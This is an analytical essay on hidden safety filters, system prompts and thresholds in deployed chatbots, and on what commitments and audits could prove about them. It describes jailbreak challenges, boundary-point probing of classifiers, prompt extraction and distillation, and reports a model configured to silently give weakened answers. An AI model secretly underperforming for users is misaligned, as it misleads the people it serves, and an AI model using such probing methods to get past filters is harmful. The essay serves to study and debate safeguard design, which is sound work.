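# Secret Safety Filters and System Prompts, and What Cryptographic Commitments Can Prove About Them

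## The hidden parts of a deployed AI system

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, using billions of numerical weights that its developer set during training. Few people who use a model over the internet interact with the weights alone, because the company that hosts it, the provider, adds instructions and checks. The provider often keeps some of these secret so that attackers and competitors cannot use them. It also makes public claims about the hidden parts, such as that its service refuses to help with biological weapons or that its filters rarely stop a harmless question. Outsiders have to take these claims largely on trust. Cryptographic commitments, confidential audits and secure hardware could reduce the trust they need, though how much depends on what the provider is hiding and from whom.

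### The path of one request

When someone types a question about a virus into a chat app, the provider's server adds a system prompt before the question, a block of instructions that the user normally does not see. Anthropic explains on its documentation page *System prompts* that its Claude web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours. The model receives the instructions and the question as a single text. It has learned to follow such instructions, but nothing guarantees that it will.

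A model's safety can depend heavily on its system prompt. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports tests of the new model, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had become worse in some respects at conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company addressed most of the problem by changing the system prompt of its chat service, and left retraining for future models. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, through which software developers send requests to the model directly, so an app built on the API lacks the fix unless its developer writes something equivalent.

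Next comes a safety filter, a classifier or rule that inspects a request or an answer and can block, alter or redirect it. Engineers also call it a guardrail or a safeguard. In most large services it is a second, usually smaller, AI model that outputs only a score for how likely a text is to be harmful. The input filter scores the question before the main model begins to answer. Anthropic explains in its help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that its checks also review files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services, so material the user never wrote can trigger a block.

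If the score stays below a set threshold, the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer as it is generated. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter, built at Anthropic, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. The researchers trained the filter on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content.

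Finally, a rule turns the scores into a decision. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes about the simplest such rule. Several small classifiers score the model's internal state, the program compares each score with a safety threshold, and it outputs the text only if the overall verdict is "safe". Besides delivering the text or refusing, commercial services often have the option to redirect the request to a less capable model.

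This rule is itself software, and it can fail even when the filter works correctly. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break an early version of their system. One report looked like a complete success for the attackers, until the team traced it to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer. The service delivered some harmful text even though the filter had caught it, so a true statement about a filter may not be true of the whole service.

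Newer designs have more parts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the input filter with one that reads the answer together with the question, because attackers had learned to obtain answers that looked innocent on their own. To reduce computation, a very light classifier first scores every exchange, reusing calculations the main model has already made. If that score passes a threshold, a classifier that needs more computation checks the exchange again. The system then combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and compares the result with another threshold. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first classifier sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system also starts with a light filter, which only detects the topic.

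### What a threshold decides

A filter produces a score on a scale, and the threshold turns that score into a yes or no. The table below uses invented requests and scores to show what happens when a provider changes only the threshold.

| Request | In truth | Score | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School question about proteins | harmless | 0.04 | delivered | delivered | delivered |
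| Pharmacist's question about a drug interaction | harmless | 0.22 | delivered | delivered | delivered |
| Engineer's question about malware on her server | harmless | 0.48 | blocked | delivered | delivered |
| Vaccine researcher's question about a virus | harmless | 0.71 | blocked | blocked | delivered |
| Disguised request for weapons help | harmful | 0.39 | blocked | delivered | delivered |
| Malware request spread over several messages | harmful | 0.58 | blocked | blocked | delivered |
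| Open request for malware | harmful | 0.93 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Open request for weapons help | harmful | 0.97 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| **Harmful requests missed** | | | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| **Harmless requests blocked** | | | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

No threshold gets all eight right, because the vaccine researcher scores higher than the disguised attacker. Only a better classifier could fix that. Cunningham and colleagues report such an improvement. Testers found about a quarter as many serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in the team's final system as in the previous generation, and refusals on real traffic also fell, from 0.073% to 0.050%. A poor classifier can both miss attacks and refuse harmless requests. In tests reported in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), one automated attack succeeded more than half the time against a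 model behind off-the-shelf filters, and one of those filters markedly increased refusals on a set of harmless questions.

Cunningham and colleagues mostly chose their classifiers' thresholds based on how many refusals they could accept. They ran the classifiers over WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of them. With 100,000 conversations, the threshold would fall just below the hundredth-highest score. For the first stage of an earlier two-stage design, where a high score led only to a second check, they instead set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attack examples.

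Outsiders would learn very little from a threshold published by itself. A threshold of 0.5 may be strict in one classifier and lax in another, and retraining a classifier can change how strict 0.5 is.

### One set of weights, two services

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, show how much the parts around a model matter. According to the system card, Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5" but has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, which at first were organisations that defend critical software.

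Mythos 5 and Fable 5 behave very differently where the filters act and almost identically elsewhere. In its launch post, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. When the company ran cyber evaluations on Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests, the classifiers kept it from making any progress. In normal use, the chat apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch, and the company considered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 effectively the same for those sessions. It also planned a third variant for selected biologists, which would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber filters.

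Anthropic has kept to this pattern. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, published in September, presents two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. In November the company launched Fable 5.2 and, for verified organisations only, a Mythos 5.2 with "the same capabilities", according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for all of this. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, called the two June models identical apart from Fable's restrictions, but noted that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available at the time. Anthropic's descriptions do not quite match either. Its launch post says that safeguards are lifted "in some areas" for Mythos 5, while its developer page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says that Mythos 5 does not include the classifiers that let Fable 5 decline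 requests. Both may be accurate for different customers. An outsider cannot check, and proof that a service runs a particular set of weights would not help, because those weights are compatible with either behaviour.

A single service can also change from one day to the next. The day after Fable 5 launched, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. By the time he published *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have retrained the classifier or moved its threshold, or something else in the first conversation, such as stored memory, may have raised the score. Users can't tell which explanation is right.

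### Four things a provider can hide

"Secret safeguards" can mean at least four different things, and a provider may be open about some of them and closed about others.

A developer may hide that a safeguard exists. Users will then attribute its effects to the model's own judgement or lack of ability, and they have no reason to ask about it. Clear examples are hard to find, but one case comes close. Simon Willison, a programmer who compares the system prompts that Anthropic publishes, noticed that the prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool with which the model can end abusive conversations (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). When he asked the model about the tool anyway, it produced detailed rules and attributed them to further instructions, which the service adds after the published prompt depending on the features in use.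 A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, because models can make such things up. But Anthropic states in its documentation that it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use versions "which these pages don't publish".

In that statement, Anthropic discloses that the other versions exist but withholds their content, which is a different kind of secrecy. A system prompt's content is its wording, while a filter's content includes its rules, its training examples and its own weights. A provider can release some of this content and withhold the rest. Sharma and colleagues, for example, printed their constitutions in full but left out other details "to preserve system security". Anthropic's help article on Fable 5 lists the areas its filters cover, including offensive hacking techniques and "a large fraction" of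 the biology questions that could serve good or bad ends. A user can learn from the list roughly what the filters cover, but not whether they cover a given question about virology.

The threshold is another secret, which a provider can keep while publishing a good deal about its effects. Anthropic has said that Fable 5's safeguards are cautiously tuned and are active in under 5% of sessions. That rate depends on the classifier, the threshold and the mix of users, so nobody can work out the threshold from it. Published rates are also hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05% of queries, but one session can hold many queries and the Fable filters cover more subjects, so the gap of up to a hundredfold does not show how much stricter the Fable filters are.

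Finally, a provider may hide whether a safeguard acted on a particular request. Anthropic is now fairly open about this. Within days of Fable 5's launch, it dropped a plan to weaken some answers without telling the user. Its apps show a notice when they switch models. For developers, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists what a response contains after a refusal: a marker that the request was refused, the policy area that triggered the classifier, and the name of the model that eventually answered, if one did. The policy area can be blank, and Anthropic does not publish which substitute it uses for each model and kind of request.

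Users learn even less about the filters from an answer than from a refusal. The field that explains a refusal is empty whenever the service delivers an answer normally, whether the filter scored the request as harmless or never ran. An ordinary response therefore provides no evidence that the filters check every request, which is the claim a provider most wants people to believe.

### Evidence without disclosure

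Proposals for closing such gaps use a few tools. A commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of data, such as a system prompt, without revealing it. If the provider later shows someone the data, that person can check that it is the original. An auditor is an outside party whom the provider allows to see confidential components and report on them. An attestation is a signed statement identifying the code that an isolated part of a processor or cloud machine loaded and the data it handled. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, the provider could prove that a hidden filter scored a certain request below its threshold.

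Commitments suit secret content and thresholds, which a provider can fix in advance. Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs can provide evidence of whether a filter acted. Safeguards whose existence is secret are harder to deal with, since a provider can commit to five components and run a sixth. Each tool also adds expense, slows the system or exposes it to attackers, and a provider will accept these drawbacks only if the evidence supports a claim it wants or is legally required to make. Can the public hold a provider to what it says about its prompts, filters and thresholds if they stay secret?

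## Why providers keep filters and prompts secret

Providers give two main reasons for keeping safeguards secret. Disclosure would save attackers work, and it would give competitors prompts, training data and tuning that cost money to develop. Anthropic gives both reasons at the front of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes how the company tries to stop people from using its models to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic published only a redacted version of the report. It said the internal version has more detail on "proprietary company information" and "information that could enable threat actors", and also includes some unfinished analyses. The two reasons justify hiding different things, but readers can't tell which one explains a given omission.

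### How secrecy slows an attacker

An attacker has to find out by trial and error what gets past a hidden filter. In a public challenge that Anthropic describes in the same report, participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early version of the company's classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. They also had feedback that a real attacker would lack, from a grader that scored their answers against a list of expected details, and they needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question.

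These figures show how hard the whole defence was to break, but not how much of that difficulty came from secrecy. To find out, Anthropic would have had to repeat the challenge with a classifier that participants could inspect.

The argument that secrecy hinders attackers is strongest for the filter's own weights. Someone with a copy could test a million phrasings overnight on a private computer and send the provider only the one that scored lowest. If the only copy is on the provider's servers, every attempt must go through them, and the provider can look for suspicious patterns. Anthropic runs a second set of classifiers over past traffic to find attempted jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent). These classifiers can be more powerful than the live filters because no user is waiting for an answer.

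Each extra attempt gives the provider another chance to detect the attacker. Suppose secrecy forces the attacker to make *k* extra attempts, and the provider notices each one independently with probability *p*. The attacker escapes notice on all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table gives this probability for some invented values of *k* and *p*.

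| Extra attempts (*k*) | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10% | 41% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 99% |
| 200 | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the provider notices 2% of attempts, an attacker who needs five attempts has about a 10% chance of being caught, and one who needs fifty has a 64% chance. If publishing the filter cut the number needed from fifty to five, the provider would have to notice about 18% of attempts to catch as many attackers as before. Secrecy helps much less when monitoring is poor. If the provider notices only 0.5% of attempts, even an attacker who makes fifty will probably escape notice.

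The formula assumes that attempts are independent. In practice an attacker usually varies one idea, and a monitor that misses it in one wording may well miss it in the next. Suppose half of all attackers use a style that the monitor notices 4% of the time, and the other half use a style it never notices. The average detection rate is still 2%, but the chance of catching an attacker in fifty attempts falls from 64% to about 44%. The formula can also underestimate the chance of catching an attacker, if one suspicious request leads the provider to watch an account more closely.

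The formula also assumes that detection stops the attacker. An attacker who spreads fifty attempts over ten accounts still has a 64% chance of being detected on at least one of them. But if the provider can't link the accounts, it will on average close about one and leave the other nine open.

A single public leak can remove the benefit of secrecy against every attacker at once. With *p* at 2%, if 100 attackers each need fifty attempts to get past a hidden filter, the provider would notice about 64 of them. It would notice about 10 if someone published enough of the design to cut the work to five attempts, and two if someone published a jailbreak that works the first time. Any attacker who got through could be the source of the leak. If ten attackers make fifty attempts each, the chance that at least one escapes notice is about 99%. Cryptographers have long designed against this weakness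 by following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Anthropic considers public jailbreaks the most important threat to its safeguards. According to its 2025 report, it pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks that work across a whole subject, and it hires firms to watch forums and black markets for them. It can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. Attackers may then have to start probing again, so a provider that reacts quickly can undo some of the damage from a leak. In a post on the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposed rating the severity of jailbreaks on four measures, one of which is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. On that measure, a public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero.

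### What a competitor could copy

Providers spend a good deal on the rules, training examples, testing and tuning for a safety filter before they can use it. A competitor that obtained the examples and settings could skip most of this work. System prompts are even easier to copy because they are plain text. Companies have less reason to pay for such work if rivals can take it for free, which is also a common justification for trade-secret law. If companies invested less in safety filters, the public would be less protected.

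Providers' recent statements about copying mostly concern the models themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes distillation, in which someone trains a "student" model on the answers of a better one. In one campaign, Google identified over 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini models write out their full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google counters such attempts in order to protect "proprietary logic and specialized training data", and some of its defences "can degrade student model performance".

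The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, makes a similar case in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It says that companies typically hide a model's full reasoning from users, and that rivals try to extract it to use as training data. Some rivals ask the model to grade an answer and explain the grade in detail, which reveals its criteria for quality and how it identifies errors. The Forum also argues that a model trained on another model's outputs may acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

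That safety argument does not apply to the safeguards. A rival that copied a good safety filter would probably run a safer service, and only the company that paid for the filter would be directly worse off. OpenAI accepted that loss for some of its classifiers when it released a set of them openly in 2025. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought attackers might benefit at first, but the risk was probably worth taking. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "short-term pain" followed by defences that are hard to get around. He also pointed out that OpenAI had other safeguards, so the release does not show that a company would publish a filter it depends on.

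Anthropic's behaviour suggests that neither argument matters much for prompts. It publishes its core prompts, and it says in its post on cyber safeguards that it does not intend to prevent techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt.

### The invisible safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it went further than hiding how a safeguard works. Its launch post named three areas in which classifiers would pass a request to Claude Opus 4.8 and inform the user every time: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. But page 13 of the 319-page system card described a fourth area in which users would not be informed. This was "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them.

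In the original passage, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well. Anthropic said it could do this by changing the text that the model receives, adding numbers to the model's internal state that push its behaviour in a chosen direction (a "steering vector"), or training a small set of extra weights. It estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

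Anthropic explained that it was concerned about speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also affect "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

The hidden restriction drew fierce criticism from people who disagree about much else. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports some of it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening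 it for everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared the restriction would hold back medical research that depends on AI.

Some of these objections would apply equally to an open refusal, but others concerned the secrecy itself. Understanding AI reported worries that academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model, since a low score might reflect either its ability or the safeguard. Lambert asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did in the other three areas. He thought the difference suggested that the company was protecting its market position.

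*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) is mostly critical, but it also gives the best argument for silence. Many automated attacks send a model thousands of variations of a prompt and use each result to choose the next. The UK's AI Security Institute had recently published one such method, boundary-point jailbreaking, which requires only knowing whether the classifier flagged each attempt. Notifying users when a prompt is flagged gives attackers that information. If the service instead returns a slightly worse answer, the attacker has to judge the quality of every answer, which is slow and uncertain.

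Readers of the essay disagreed about how much this would help. One thought a Chinese developer would need only a few hours to learn to recognise the weakened answers. Another replied that someone who has never seen the model's full ability has nothing to compare them with. A well-funded laboratory could detect some weakened answers by setting tasks with known solutions or running the code it receives, but each test takes more work than reading a notice. Without a notice, an attack would therefore take more attempts and more work, but it would still be possible.

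The essay also asks why, if this method works so well, Anthropic did not use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons. One possible answer is that mistakes users don't know about could do great harm in those areas. For example, a hospital's security team might ask Fable 5 to check its software, unknowingly receive a weakened answer, and leave a serious flaw in place.

On Wednesday evening, less than two days after the release, Anthropic agreed to make Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible. Its developer account on X, ClaudeDevs, gave the fullest explanation in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. Visible ones "can be probed, so they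 have to be robust, which takes time", whereas it could aim invisible ones more narrowly and expect very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

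In the same post, Anthropic warned that if people can see when a filter acts, they can reword a request until it gets through. To stop them, the provider has to filter more strictly, which also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic therefore expected more false positives until it had improved the classifiers. One reader of the essay reported that the new version had switched him to Opus 4.8 while he was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said the answer was good enough that he would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

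His experience also shows why outsiders could not test the claim that the invisible version produced very few false positives. People can report mistakes only if they know about them. The essay makes this point and adds a related worry that a silent safeguard could gradually cover more topics, and users who noticed worse answers would not know whether to blame the safeguard or the model.

Anthropic later justified the remaining restriction in comments to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, citing partly its terms of service and partly national security. For example, it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their AI chips. These are reasons to refuse certain requests, but not to hide the refusal from users, and Anthropic was by then notifying them anyway.

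Press reports have misdescribed the original safeguard. Distillation had visible safeguards from the start, but several outlets, including WinBuzzer (2026), described the original safeguard as a measure against it. According to the original card, Fable 5 itself would give weaker answers and would not switch to a less capable model, but Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it would silently switch. Readers can no longer check this in the current card, because Anthropic replaced the passage on June 11 with a description of the visible version. Anthropic recorded the change in the card's changelog, but the original wording survives mainly in other people's quotations.

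### Which secrets the two arguments support

Neither argument gives a provider much reason to hide that a safeguard exists. Attackers discover a visible filter the first time it blocks them, and a competitor can't build anything just from knowing that a rival has one. There is more reason to hide a silent safeguard, because attackers who don't know about it won't try to get around it, but secrecy also keeps everyone else from objecting to it. Critics read about Fable 5's restriction in the system card and forced a change within two days. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the model's documentation did not disclose the restriction. Had that been true, critics would have had to discover it from the model's answers.

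Both arguments are much stronger for hiding a filter's weights and training examples than for hiding a description of what it covers. Attackers who had the weights could practise unobserved, and competitors who had the training examples could save money. Anthropic's post on cyber safeguards lists dozens of activities, from ransomware, which Anthropic means to block, to ordinary debugging, which it means to allow. Such a list helps legitimate users know what to expect but gives attackers little information about which wording would succeed.

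A provider can also keep a filter secret from the public while letting selected outsiders test how well it works. Anthropic had the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK government's AI Security Institute test several versions of its classifiers before it released models such as Claude Opus 4. Attackers and competitors gain nothing from such testing if the testers keep the details confidential. The two arguments for secrecy therefore support withholding a filter from the public more than withholding it from all outsiders.

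A threshold would be of little use to competitors, since the value means little without its classifier. Attackers also gain little from the number unless they can see the scores. It would help them most if the classifier's weights leaked, because they would then know how low a request's score has to be to pass. Anyone who can see which requests the service blocks can look for the boundary without knowing the number, as boundary-point jailbreaking does. Anthropic says that it set a larger "safety margin" for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, but it doesn't disclose the threshold.

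Hiding that a safeguard acted on a particular request protects the service better than hiding only where the threshold is, because attackers lose the feedback they need to find the threshold. It can also hinder distillation, since a competitor would not know which answers to leave out of the training data. But it does more harm to ordinary users. They can respond to a visible refusal by rephrasing the question, complaining or going to another provider, even if they don't know the threshold. A user who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may instead abandon a good research idea because the code failed, or publish a benchmark result that is too low.

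The two kinds of secrecy therefore need different justifications. A provider can defend a secret threshold by arguing that the number would help some attackers and that users could do little with it. To defend an invisible intervention, the provider would also have to show that very few innocent people receive worse answers, and that the harm to them is small compared with the misuse the intervention prevents. Anthropic's figure of 0.03% does not settle this, because it is an estimate of how often the safeguard would act, whether correctly or by mistake.

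## The objection to security through obscurity

Many computer security specialists would reject the case for hidden filters because they see them as security through obscurity, meaning protection that depends on attackers not knowing how the defence works. This objection is over a century old and grew out of work on ciphers, which differ from safety filters in ways that affect whether it applies.

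### What Kerckhoffs asked of a cipher

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military telegraph cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not need secrecy, so that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble (Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, 2023). The third is that people must be able to remember the key without notes and change it easily. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who cite the second requirement often forget that the third requires keys to be easy to change.

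The two requirements work together. Suppose an army has the same cipher machine at a thousand posts and the enemy captures one. If the army relied on a secret design, it has to replace all thousand machines and retrain everyone, but if it relied on a secret key, it only has to send out a new key. Petitcolas concludes more generally that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

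Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put the principle more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Under either man's version, a designer can keep the design secret but must assume that the enemy already has it.

Kerckhoffs thought publishing attacks was useful. He showed in print how to break the ciphers of his day and insisted that this did not make him a bad citizen. He believed officers would keep making mistakes that exposed even good ciphers until they learned to break ciphers themselves.

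The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice about ordinary computers. Its *Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008) lists "open design" as a principle: "System security should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components." The guide also recommends using several layers of defence and making a break-in more work than it is worth to an attacker. NIST does accept some secrecy. Its catalogue of security controls, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, includes "concealment and misdirection". These can confuse and delay attackers, but they make a system more complex to manage. Under this guidance, a provider may hide its filter as long as the service would still be reasonably safe if the filter leaked.

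### A filter has no key

*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks, but they can't easily vary the design. And if a computer picks the key at random, the defender can calculate how hard it is to guess. A key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to get through them all.

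A learned filter has neither advantage. Its weights determine which requests it blocks, so they are both the design and the secret. A provider can train a new filter after a leak, but it will probably use many of the same examples, and the new filter may share many of the old one's blind spots. Researchers have known for over a decade that inputs made to fool one classifier often fool others. Nobody can calculate how many attempts an attacker will need, either, so the provider has to estimate the number by paying people to attack the filter.

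A filter also reveals some of its secret whenever it visibly acts. Someone who sends it thousands of requests sees which ones it blocks and gradually learns where the boundary is, whereas intercepting thousands of messages in a good modern cipher reveals nothing useful about the key.

A threshold is more like a key in that it is short and the provider can change it in seconds. But a threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only about a hundred possible values, and most of them would make the service useless or unsafe. Changing the threshold also alters how many harmless requests the filter blocks, whereas one random key works as well as another. A system prompt is also easy to replace, but the new one has to describe the same product and much the same rules, so anyone who has read the old one already knows most of it.

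The post points out that armed forces sometimes have no key to rely on either. A navy can't encrypt a troopship, so it has to keep the route secret. If nobody can build a filter that withstands an attacker who has its weights, AI providers are in the same position, and criticising them for not relying on a key makes little sense. Critics can still fairly ask how much worse the service would be after a leak, and what other defences the provider has in case one happens.

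### How often attackers can try, and what they learn

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Peter Swire (2001) tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy so much more than cryptographers do. His first example is a pit covered by leaves, which works well against the first trespasser but badly against the second if the first survived or a friend saw him fall. Hiding a defence is therefore most useful when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and can't share what they learned.

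Most computer systems fail all three conditions. The US military was already reporting over 10,000 attacks a month on its computers when Swire wrote. A hacker can test a copy of a popular program at home until an attack works, then post the method for everyone else. Video game players do much the same when they share ways past a difficult level.

Swire's second example is a hidden camera. Trespassers who fall into a pit learn where it is, but they can walk past a camera many times without learning anything, as long as the owner doesn't publish the pictures. He concluded that secrecy remains useful for surveillance even when attackers can try repeatedly.

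In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Swire also considered how much disclosure helps the defenders. Outsiders may find a flaw and suggest a fix, or other users of the same system may learn that they need one. He thought this benefit was greatest when many separate organisations use a system and nobody can reach all of them privately or order them to install a fix. An army gains less from publishing because it can do both.

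These conditions apply differently to a system prompt, a filter's weights and a threshold.

**Attempts.** An attacker can make far more attempts against a chat service than an army can against a fort, but fewer than a hacker can against a program at home. The security specialist Dave Aitel, one of Swire's critics, argued in *Security & Obscurity* (2004) that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true of software on someone else's computer. Aitel's objection therefore applies to a filter that anyone can download, but not to a hosted one. Publishing the weights would remove the limit on attempts, but publishing a prompt or a threshold would not.

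**Learning.** An attacker who obtains a system prompt learns the whole prompt at once. A visible refusal reveals much less about a filter's weights, since it shows only that one request fell on the wrong side of the boundary. It doesn't reveal the threshold, but attackers can manage without it. Anthropic complains that people can probe visible safeguards, which means that a filter works like a pit. The classifiers it runs over past traffic work more like a camera, because they don't respond to the user. In a comment on the blog of Shostack, another security specialist, Swire agreed that how much attackers learn is often hard to estimate, and named surveillance as the one clear case.

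A system prompt or a jailbreak fits in a single post online, so attackers can easily share it. Stolen weights would spread just as easily, and a threshold would be worth sharing only once the weights had been stolen. Swire's interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, since many attackers follow a script and give up when one step fails. But publication speeds up the spread. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets when the software flaws they exploited became fully public than when the finders disclosed them in a limited way.

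A defender can undo some of this by changing the defences. Swire suggested doing this at random, or even shipping software in millions of slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy might fail on the next. A provider could switch between several filters in the same way, but each would need its own testing, and users would find that the same question passed one day and failed the next.

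If a system prompt is published, ordinary readers can spot a mistake or a political slant in it. Finding weaknesses in weights takes experts, and the provider can hire them under a confidentiality agreement without publishing the weights. A threshold by itself gives outsiders little to review. The provider of a hosted service can install a fix for every user at once, so it doesn't need to publish a flaw to get it repaired.

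### Where secrecy is easiest to defend

Swire arranged the two effects of disclosure in a table with four cases. Each part of an AI service fits one of these cases reasonably well, although Swire was not writing about AI and some placements are debatable.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: a threshold by itself | Open source: a system prompt |
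| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: methods for monitoring past traffic | Information sharing: a filter's weights |

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the monitoring methods and hardest for the system prompt. A prompt that would help attackers a lot probably contains something that should not be there, such as a password. The weights are harder to judge because both effects are large, which again favours confidential testing.

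The answer changes if thousands of companies run the same filter on their own machines. They all need to know about its flaws, and its maker can't force them to update. By Swire's reasoning, such a filter belongs closer to the open-source case, even though its weights are just as useful to attackers.

Swire concluded that publishing the code of Carnivore, a US government system for intercepting e-mail, was probably not justified on security grounds alone but might be for other reasons, such as checking that its operators obeyed the law. Similarly, a chatbot provider may have good reason to hide how it detects attackers, but that does not justify hiding from users that it scans their conversations.

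Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Swire argued in 2001 that companies with monopoly power will tend to hide more than is good for society, and in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* he treated competition as a separate motive. Competition can also favour openness, for example when an open standard attracts customers. If a provider says it is hiding a prompt for security, one test is whether it would publish the prompt if it had no rivals.

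### Open and closed systems in theory

Swire's model doesn't determine whether outside review helps defenders more than publication helps attackers. Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that the two effects cancel exactly under certain assumptions. He used a model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it and fix its bugs.

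Early testing finds the bugs that show up most often, and the remaining ones take longer to find. After *t* hours of testing, the chance that the next hour reveals a failure is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose that hiding the code makes every bug take λ times as long to find. If the code is hidden only after *t* hours of open testing, an attacker finds failures at a rate of *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers also had to work without seeing the code, their *t* hours found only as many bugs as *t*/λ hours of open testing would have. The attacker's rate is then *K*/(λ × *t*/λ), or *K*/*t*, the same as if the code had been open to both testers and attacker.

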